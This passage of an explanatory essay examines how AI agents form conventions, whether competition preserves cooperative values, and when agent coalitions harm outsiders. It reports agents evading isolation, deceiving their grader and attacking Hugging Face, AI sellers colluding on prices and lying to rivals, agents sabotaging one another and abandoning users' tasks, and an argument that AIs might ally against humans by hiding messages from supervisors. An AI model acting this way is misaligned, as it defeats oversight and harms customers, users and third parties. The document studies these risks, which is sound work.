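The close result for F and J supports the reply, because agents with no strong preference still had to find a common name through play. But shared training can matter even if no model has memorized the game. Agents that run on the same model start with the same bias, and Ashery and colleagues found in a simpler mathematical version of the game that a stronger bias makes a population converge faster. Choosing M 40 times out of 40 seems to reflect a preference the agents already had more than a convention they negotiated.

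A later experiment removed the rewards as well. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes work by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Most models tended to follow the majority, so a small majority could grow until the whole group agreed.

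The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000, the largest group tested. These are all older models, and the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups. De Marzo warns that conformity alone could lead a population of individually well-behaved agents to a harmful consensus.

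Agents from different developers may find it harder to agree. In the experiment by Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the same light signal in opposite ways. A convention that seems obvious to every copy of one model can therefore fail the fourth test when another model joins. The naming game and De Marzo's experiment provide no evidence on the third test, since no agent or group in them could gain by breaking the convention.

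## Whether competition preserves cooperative values

A norm that every agent accepts can still disappear if the agents that ignore it make more copies of themselves. The best-known statement of this worry is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for the pressure on competitors to give up things they value to get ahead. Once they have all done so, they are all worse off and none has an advantage over the others.

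### The selection argument

Applied to AI agents, the argument has four steps.

1. Software agents can copy themselves cheaply, so their number grows until computing power or some other resource runs short.
2. After that, agents that turn more of their income into copies crowd out those that turn less of it into copies.
3. Acting on any value other than growth uses income that could have paid for copies.
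4. Agents with such values therefore dwindle until almost none are left.

Competition can nearly eliminate a cooperative value that slows growth only slightly. Suppose one kind of agent doubles its numbers every generation, while another spends 1% of its income on flood relief and so grows by a factor of 1.98. If the two kinds start out equally common, the charitable agents make up less than 0.7% of the population after 500 generations. Humans would take more than 10,000 years to go through that many generations, but agents that copied themselves every hour would take three weeks.

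Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have restrained such races so far, and that technology weakens these restraints. For example, an employer can push human workers only so far because they need sleep, which programs don't.

The third step is the weakest. An agent that wants a good future can put all its income into growth now, grow as fast as any rival, and act on its values later. This doesn't work for rules of conduct, since an agent can't postpone being honest. But following a rule of conduct may attract enough partners to make up for any growth the agent loses by following it.

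### Millidge's reply

The AI researcher Beren Millidge developed this last point in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. Millidge argued that human values are a product of harsh competition. People with friends get help when they are in trouble, and anger makes people punish cheats. A group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone, so competition favours the feelings that hold groups together.

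Millidge also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. This is good evidence that selection need not leave a single type of agent, but it does not show that competition produces kindness. The evidence for that comes mostly from humans and other social animals. One reader of the talk objected that evolution could have given a tool-using social species very different instincts from ours.

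### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

Millidge names six conditions for cooperative values to evolve, and doesn't claim that they evolve everywhere. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than people do. Roughly equal power and limited computation are the two most likely to fail as AI improves.

**Roughly equal power.** Agents can band together against a bully only if the bully is weaker than all of them combined. Millidge observes that being more powerful than any other agent is far from being more powerful than all of them together. The coalition also has to hold together. Suppose one agent controls 40% of all computing power and three others control 20% each. The three could outweigh the strongest agent, but the strongest needs to win over only one of them to have a majority. Even with many agents, power may be unevenly spread, since one developer or customer may control thousands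 of them.

**Positive-sum dealings.** Agents that work for people usually have something to trade, because their customers want many different things. Millidge worries about agents with a single unlimited goal. Such agents may gain little from a deal beyond avoiding the damage of a fight, as the example of paperclips and staples showed.

**Agents need norms against cheating only if cheating is possible.** Millidge imagines AIs that read one another's internal states so well that deception becomes impossible. Today's agents can't do this, so they still need such norms. It's less clear that they would enforce them. Anger leads people to punish cheats even at a loss to themselves, but the language models in the experiments described earlier mostly avoided punishing others when it meant a loss for themselves.

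**Memory and reputation.** Software can keep complete records for as long as anyone pays to store them, but an agent with a bad record may be able to return under a new name. Current models also make poor use of the records they get. (The transcript of the talk has tit-for-tat start by not cooperating. In fact it opens by cooperating, and this matters, because two agents that opened by defecting and then copied each other would defect forever.)

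Agents can already exchange long messages in seconds, and Millidge expects them to transfer internal states directly. Such communication makes good agreements easier to find, but it doesn't make agents keep them, and models from different developers can still interpret the same signal in opposite ways.

**Limited computation.** Millidge, like Dai, describes values as rules of thumb that save people from working out when cooperation benefits them. An agent that could always work this out would not need the rules. Current models can already do so in simple single-round games. This is much harder when many agents deal with each other over months, so rules of thumb should remain useful there for longer.

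### Cooperative behaviour without cooperative values

Even if AI agents met all six conditions, competition might preserve cooperation but not the values behind it. A critic of the talk distinguishes three reasons an agent might act like a friend.

- It cares about the other agent for its own sake.
- It has learned that friendly behaviour pays, and keeps it up out of habit.
- It calculates each time that friendly behaviour pays.

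The critic thinks Millidge's account blurs the difference between caring and habit. People easily drop habits that stop being useful, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar. An agent that cooperates out of habit would likewise betray its partner once betrayal became profitable, only a little later than an agent that calculates every time.

Selection acts on agents' behaviour rather than their motives. An agent that calculates well can cooperate whenever a caring agent would benefit from cooperating, and defect whenever defecting would benefit it more. The caring agent has an advantage only if calculation takes substantial resources, or if others can tell the two apart and prefer the caring agent as a partner. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had to meet the second condition.

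The critic added that an AI that acquires more chips can run copies of itself on them instead of looking for partners. Another reader pointed out that machines could trust and help one another without including humans. Millidge largely agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always, and that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans.

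Agents might also merge, which would end the competition between them. Millidge suggests that a merged mind would need values with broad appeal, since an agent that doesn't care about paperclips won't join one that cares only about them. The critic answers that the agent could bargain for its own values to get a small weight in the merged mind's goal, which would make broad appeal unnecessary.

### When selection favours a partly moral preference

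Millidge's argument is informal, but economists have studied a precise version of the question. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) asked which preferences survive if agents act on their preferences but multiply according to their payoffs. They found that the surviving preferences combine selfishness with a principle associated with Immanuel Kant, to act as one would want everyone to act.

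Let π(x, y) be the payoff to an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y. An agent of the type they call *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The term π(x, x) is what the agent would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's *degree of morality*. When κ is 0 the agent is selfish, and when κ is 1 it considers only what would happen if both acted alike.

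In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, such an agent assigns these values to its options.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating** | 2 | 2κ |
| **Defecting** | 3 − 2κ | 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting in both columns if κ is at least 1/2. The agent is indifferent at exactly 1/2 and always cooperates above it. The change can also be more gradual. With payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator, two agents of this type both defect if κ is below 1/4 and both cooperate if it is above 2/3. Between those values they choose at random, cooperating two thirds of the time when κ is 1/2.

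The value of κ that selection favours depends on who meets whom. The *index of assortativity*, σ, is the chance that an agent of a rare new type meets another of its own type, beyond what random matching would give. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. It is one half for siblings who each inherit their type from one randomly chosen parent.

Selection favours a κ equal to σ, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector gets 1 when it meets another defector, which happens with probability σ, and 3 when it meets a cooperator. Its average is 3 − 2σ, which is less than the cooperators' 2 if σ is above one half. In a population of defectors, a rare cooperator averages 2σ, which is more than the defectors' 1 if σ is above one half. So cooperation spreads and lasts when σ is above that threshold. If σ is 0.3, the favoured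 type has a κ of 0.3 and defects just as a selfish agent would.

The general theorem makes several assumptions.

- Agents from a large population meet in pairs and play a symmetric game whose payoffs change continuously with their strategies.
- They know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it, but they can't observe a particular partner's preferences.
- Everyone plays a best reply given that knowledge, and types with higher payoffs spread.

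Under these assumptions, homo moralis with κ equal to σ resists every rare type that behaves differently, provided that homo moralis has only one best reply to each strategy it might play in equilibrium. A type that always ends up playing the same strategy can be invaded if homo moralis with that κ would not play that strategy. This second result also requires that, for every strategy, some possible type is committed to playing it.

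### Does like meet like among AI agents?

σ depends on how often a new kind of agent meets its own kind, so it can be low even though most AI agents run on a few model families. If customers adopt a new kind of agent one at a time and it deals with whoever comes along, it will mostly meet the established kinds, and σ will be close to 0. If a firm instead gives all its agents a new disposition and 60% of their dealings are with one another, σ is about 0.6. Selection would therefore favour cooperation more inside firms or platforms than in open markets.

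How agents are matched would matter less if they could observe one another's preferences. Alger and Weibull note that evolution then usually favours preferences other than pure selfishness, even when agents meet at random. These preferences may be kind or spiteful, since spite can also be an advantage when others can see it.

The theorem also needs correcting. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample in which homo moralis earns 3.75 and a rare type that chooses at random between two levels of effort earns about 3.7512. Restricting which new types may appear can exclude this case. More seriously, the result fails when agents can settle on random strategies or on different roles. In those cases, ordinary altruists, who give their partner's payoff a weight of σ, do better.

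Suppose either of two agents can repair a shared server at a cost of 1, and a working server is worth 4 to each. If both have a κ of one half, both repair it and get 3 each, because each compares repairing with what would happen if neither did. Two altruists can instead let one of them do the work, so one gets 3 and the other 4. This difference doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because an altruist also needs a weight of one half to cooperate there.

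Akdeniz and colleagues find only mixed support for the theory in nature. Human populations are no more sorted by kinship than those of many other animals, yet human morality extends to unrelated strangers. Humans are also unusually good at guessing one another's preferences, but the theorem assumes agents can't observe them.

### Prosocial values by prompt

Developers can try to install cooperative values directly instead of waiting for selection to produce them. The simplest way is to describe a character in the prompt. Phelps and Russell did this with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023). They wrote three prompts for each of four characters (cooperative, altruistic, competitive and selfish) and three neutral prompts. For example, one altruistic prompt described a selfless philanthropist, and one selfish prompt described a cunning strategist.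 They also varied details such as the partner's pronoun and the names of the options to create 450 simulated participants, 90 per group.

Each participant played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four kinds of partner: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two versions of tit-for-tat, one of which opened by defecting. Players got $5 each if both cooperated and $3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $7 and the other player got nothing. Participants also played a *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money.

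Altruistic and cooperative characters cooperated most, competitive and selfish ones least, and neutral ones fell in between. The prompts worked better in the dictator game than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the results supported only some of the researchers' predictions. The instructions for the prisoner's dilemma told every participant, including the philanthropist, to earn as much money as possible, which may have weakened the prompts' effect.

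A prompt is easy to change, however, and a customer who profits from a selfish agent can write a selfish prompt.

### Prosocial values by training

*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training a finished model further on a narrower task. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. The model saw only the previous round, and the actions had neutral labels. It trained for 1,000 episodes against either tit-for-tat or a second model that was also learning. The table shows what the model learned from each reward when it played against tit-for-tat.

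| Reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| Its own points | Defected |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated | Almost never broke the rule, and mostly cooperated |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperated |
| Its own points, minus the same penalty | Cooperated and defected about equally often, but avoided breaking the rule |

The selfish training didn't produce a successful selfish agent. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, while cooperation earns 3 every round. The model failed to learn this, probably because training rewarded each move only for that round's payoff.

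Tennant and colleagues also trained models with a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then with a moral reward for 500 more. The models partly unlearned their selfishness during the second phase, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained only with the moral reward.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) connects this work to Alger and Weibull's theory. It calculates how a selfish agent and a homo moralis would play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and fine-tunes one copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. The two models also differed on moral dilemmas and in a simulated market with two competing sellers.

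### Selfish opponents

Whether trained cooperation survives selfish opponents depends on whether it is conditional on what the opponent does. The model that Tennant and colleagues rewarded for the players' combined score cooperated whatever its partner had done. Against a constant defector, it would score nothing while the defector scored 4 points every round. The model they trained not to betray cooperators usually defected after its partner had defected, which limits its losses.

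Cooperative agents could survive selection if they cooperate only with agents that cooperate back. Suppose agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A tit-for-tat agent gets 20 against another tit-for-tat agent and 9 against a constant defector, which gets 12. Two defectors get 10 each. If agents meet at random, tit-for-tat agents earn more than defectors once they make up more than a ninth of the population. Unconditional cooperators always earn less than defectors, however common they are.

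Ordinary models also differ in how they respond to opponents. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in moral settings, such as a choice about green production. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly cooperative overall but adapted strongly to opponents that always defected. DeepSeek-R1 defected whatever its opponent did.

### New games

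Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other two-player games, with new labels for the actions and a partner that moved at random. The model trained on the rule almost never betrayed a cooperator in any of them. The model trained on the joint total kept cooperating even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total, so it had learned to cooperate out of habit rather than to maximise the total. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests they had partly learned to choose a particular word.

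*MoralReason* (2025) objects that these test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the models had learned anything general. *Pedagogical Games*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, provides a stronger test. It trained a model only on numerical games, without any moral language, and found up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games at a difficulty that suited the model. Training on reciprocity between pairs of agents didn't transfer. Similarly, Yves, a researcher in Zurich, reported in a 2026 funding application that training on single-round two-player games had not yet improved behaviour in games with many players.

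Larger models are not fully consistent in their moral judgements either. According to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a newer study by Tennant and colleagues found that four leading models changed their judgement in 0% to 22% of cases when the same moral considerations were reordered.

### Further optimisation

The unlearning experiment is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a selfish model, but the same method could probably also make a moral model selfish. Tennant and colleagues did not test this. Tewolde and colleagues argue that moral prompts and fine-tuning depend on well-meaning users and developers, and that agents that learn independently in single-round dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

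Competitive training can damage other values too. Batu El and James Zou studied models that compete for audiences in advertising, elections and social media, and found that optimising them for this competition made them misaligned. Language Log discusses their paper in *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

However, whether selection favours cooperation depends on the rules of the competition. Simulations by Tewolde and colleagues showed that it can when agents have contracts, mediators or repeated dealings. Moral training is therefore most likely to last where these mechanisms already make cooperation profitable. Competition works against it where they don't, such as in a single encounter with a stranger and no contract in place, though that is where moral training would matter most.

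## Coalitions that harm outsiders

Some cooperation that survives competition is *collusion*, which harms people or agents outside the group. A *cartel*, a group of sellers that together keep prices high, can pass every test of stability described so far, because those tests depend only on the members' payoffs.

### A cartel as a cooperative equilibrium

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) models a market in which four sellers set their prices simultaneously each round, and each unit costs a seller 1. The last column below, calculated from Lee's demand formula, shows what the market is worth to customers.

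| | Price | Profit per seller | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 1.33 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Sellers collude | 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

A seller that undercuts a cartel does best by charging about 1.60, which earns it 0.355 for one round. Under grim trigger, the others then compete forever, and the seller earns 0.12 less in every later round than it would have in the cartel. This threat sustains the cartel if the continuation probability δ is at least 0.56, only a little more than the 0.50 required in the prisoner's dilemma. Moving from competition to collusion is a Pareto improvement for the sellers and adds 0.48 to their combined profits, but it costs customers 0.66.

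Everything else that helps useful cooperation also helps the cartel. Sellers must be able to see one another's prices, just as contributors to a pool must be able to see who contributed. A pricing program that all four sellers use could serve as their mediator. Kindness among the sellers helps the cartel too, because if each seller cares half as much about every other seller's profit as about its own, all four charge 1.61 in a single round without any threat of punishment.

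Some cooperation harms an outsider without being objectionable. Suppose two delivery firms share lorries, cut their prices and take business from a third. One test for separating such cases from objectionable ones is whether the members would still gain after compensating everyone who lost. The cartel fails because its members' gain of 0.48 is less than the 0.66 that others lose, while the delivery firms may well pass. The test can't replace norms such as respect for property, because a group that steals computing time may value it more than the owner did and would then pass.

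Customers could also pay the sellers to compete. A payment of 0.55 per round would leave both sides better off than under collusion. But each customer would prefer the others to pay, and the payment would reward sellers for threatening to collude.

### High prices without communication

Language models can reach high prices without messaging one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's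 prices.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs can also arrive at the same price by competing. Judging whether sellers colluded requires knowing how far their price was above the competitive level, and Anthropic reports neither the prices nor the number of runs.

In Lee's experiment, four agents set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and could see the prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the cartel profit, markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 72%, and DeepSeek Flash 24%, averaged over 20 runs each. Markets of GPT-5 nano made no collusive profit, but only because the agents raised prices above the cartel level and drove customers away.

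The evidence that threats kept these prices high is weaker. In mixed markets that had settled, Gemini cut its price after a new undercut only about one time in five, which is a weak deterrent. The prices may have lasted partly because few agents tried to exploit them. The agents were each developer's cheapest models, with reasoning set to the minimum, so more capable models might undercut more often or punish more reliably.

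There is also evidence from real markets, though it involves older kinds of software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing programs, but not when only one had.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that share a model can act alike without agreeing on a plan. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When the researchers asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could have talked and divided up the work.

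This similarity can help a cartel, because each seller can guess what price the others will find natural. But similarity doesn't reliably produce cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

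### Agents that gave up their own success

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks formed a large, unauthorised coalition. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to deceive the program that would grade them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the grading worked.

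To help the group, some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances, and several ended their own runs this way. METR noticed no free-riding and found very few explicit trades. Repeated interaction can't explain these sacrifices, since nobody could reward an agent whose run had ended.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Organisers recruited mostly agents with little time left, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own tasks. Others gave in only after their peers pressed them. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment dropped its own attempt shortly before finishing because it judged the danger to its task too great.

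i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have been too agreeable to resist pressure, may have picked up ideas of solidarity from human writing, or may have had training that rewarded group success. OpenAI favours something close to the third, according to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them too ready to defer.

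Whatever the cause, this generosity stopped at the edge of the group. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but over 90% of those already active on the message board took part. METR found one that refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious. (METR's staff had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so they may have missed others.)

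### Would AIs side with one another against humans?

The agents in that incident ran on a few models and faced the same problem, so the case is weak evidence about agents whose goals differ. Some people hope that such agents could supervise one another, because they would have no reason to protect each other.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives a four-step argument that this would fail once AIs are much more capable than people.

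1. Several AIs of similar ability want different things, and none cares about humans.
2. Together they could take the resources that humans control, which would leave each of them with more.
3. They can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with humans. They may also be able to predict one another, inspect one another's code or hide messages from human supervisors.
4. Humans therefore have little say in the deal, and the AIs have no reason to share with an extra party.

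The essay compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and end up dividing the territory between themselves.

A reader replied that AIs partly aligned with humanity would naturally side with it, and the remaining AIs would form a rival coalition. The reader compared this with the Second World War, in which neither alliance united all the great powers against the weak. Even AIs that care nothing for humans might treat them as one more possible partner. Expecting a coalition of all AIs requires assuming that something sets humans apart, such as their ability to switch AIs off.

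The two sides make different assumptions about power. Suppose any coalition with more than half of all power can take everything.

| Power of each party | Which coalitions can win |
|---|---|
| Humans 40, two AIs 30 each | Any two parties |
| Humans 4, two AIs 48 each | Any two parties |
| Humans 4, three AIs 32 each | Any two AIs, with or without humans |
| Humans 4, one AI 60, another AI 36 | The strongest AI alone |

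With two evenly matched AIs, humans are as useful a partner at 4% of all power as at 40%, like the party with two seats in the parliament described earlier. With three such AIs, or one dominant AI, humans at 4% add nothing to any coalition. Humans' position therefore depends on whether they can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and a small change in the number or strength of AIs can remove that ability. As in that parliament, no division is stable in the first two rows, but if the winners can permanently disarm the loser, the loser can't return with a better offer.

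Trust matters as much as power. Suppose an AI gets nothing when a deal fails. If it agrees to split 100 equally with another AI, and that deal has a 95% chance of holding, it can expect 47.5 on average. If a deal with humans has only a 70% chance of holding, humans must offer the AI 68 to match that. Below 47.5% reliability, even an offer of all 100 isn't enough. An AI that cares about humans would accept less. At 70% reliability, it would accept an equal split with them if it valued their share a little over a third as much as its own.

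The essay assumes that AIs can trust one another more than they can trust humans. That may become true, but at present AIs can't reliably verify one another either. Humans have courts and a long record of enforcing contracts, which could make them more reliable partners than other AIs while those institutions still have power over AIs.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model had conflicting tasks. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly either ended the conflict by locking the others out or never settled it. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

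In many of the peaceful runs, the agents asked a human to step in, so reaching an agreement did not require excluding people. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute themselves through a contest between the three versions. The losers gave up their users' tasks, and those users had no part in the agreement.

### When people think others may use AI

Trust can also decline among people. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had participants play a single-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token put in the pool returned 0.4 to each member. The main comparison involved 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. Half learned that no one else in their group was allowed to either, and the other half that some members might be using it.

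Participants contributed an average of 9.53 tokens in the first case and 7.39 in the second, a fall of 22%. The evidence for this difference is only moderately strong (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

Participants' predictions of what others would contribute fell only slightly, from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens, but the amount they thought others would consider appropriate fell from 8.64 to 6.61. The possibility of AI use thus seems to have weakened the perceived norm more than it changed expectations about behaviour.

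Atella-Suri and Kube expected the opposite effect in a second game, where each member's return depended on the lowest effort anyone in the group made. High effort by all is an equilibrium in that game, so they thought AI advice would help people reach it. Instead, effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.40.

Whether such suspicion is justified depends on the model. When the researchers asked for advice on the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

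Suspicion of AI agents may matter less when people can see what others do than in a single round, when they know only whether a partner is labelled human or AI. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied a repeated public goods game with AI agents in small human groups, and concluded that cooperation depended on members' behaviour and not on whether they were human.

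### Evaluations, varied models and market rules

In the pricing example, counting only the players' payoffs gives a gain of 0.48, but including customers gives a loss of 0.18. Profits can also be a poor measure of harm, since Lee's GPT-5 nano markets had no collusive profit even though their customers faced prices above the cartel level. Evaluators would therefore need to decide who might be affected, then measure outsiders' losses directly. For example, a score for the July hacking tasks alone would have left out Hugging Face.

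Developers rarely test groups of agents. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson knows of only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' published model reports, a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. In it, Claude lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this to business training and to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Training agents to be harder to exploit may make them more willing to exploit others.

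Using a variety of models should make it less likely that all agents fail in the same way. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Variety is a less dependable remedy for cartels. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents weakened collusion, but differences in model size alone did not. A larger model could set a high price for a smaller one to follow.

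Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and uniform markets. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than uniform markets of their component models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only a market with one seller using each of the four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. A regulator that required only variety could therefore raise or lower prices, depending on which models sellers chose.

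Instructions not to collude have had mixed results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that agents' pricing responded to such an instruction. But Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in 2026 that a ban stated only in the prompt did not reduce collusion between pairs of sellers, while outside enforcement did.

In the pricing example, collusion earns each seller an extra 0.12 per round. If a regulator detects it 1% of the time, the fine must exceed 12 to deter it, or about 60 rounds of a seller's cartel profit. Deciding whom to fine is also hard. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and agents that merely follow one another's prices have none. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led prices upwards but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly lower prices, so a rule that punished only the seller that raised the price would miss those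 that profited most.

A market could also make undercutting harder to detect. If the other sellers notice an undercut only after five rounds, the cartel needs a δ of at least 0.89 instead of 0.56. But for agents that change prices every few seconds, five rounds pass almost at once, so the delay would have to last days or weeks. Customers still need to see prices to compare them, and a seller can pose as a customer.

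Such measures can also damage useful cooperation. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on common practices as one way to prevent failures like the flooded job queue. But agents could also use a private forum to fix prices. A forum that regulators and customers can read would be safer, though Anthropic's agents also matched prices through a public board.
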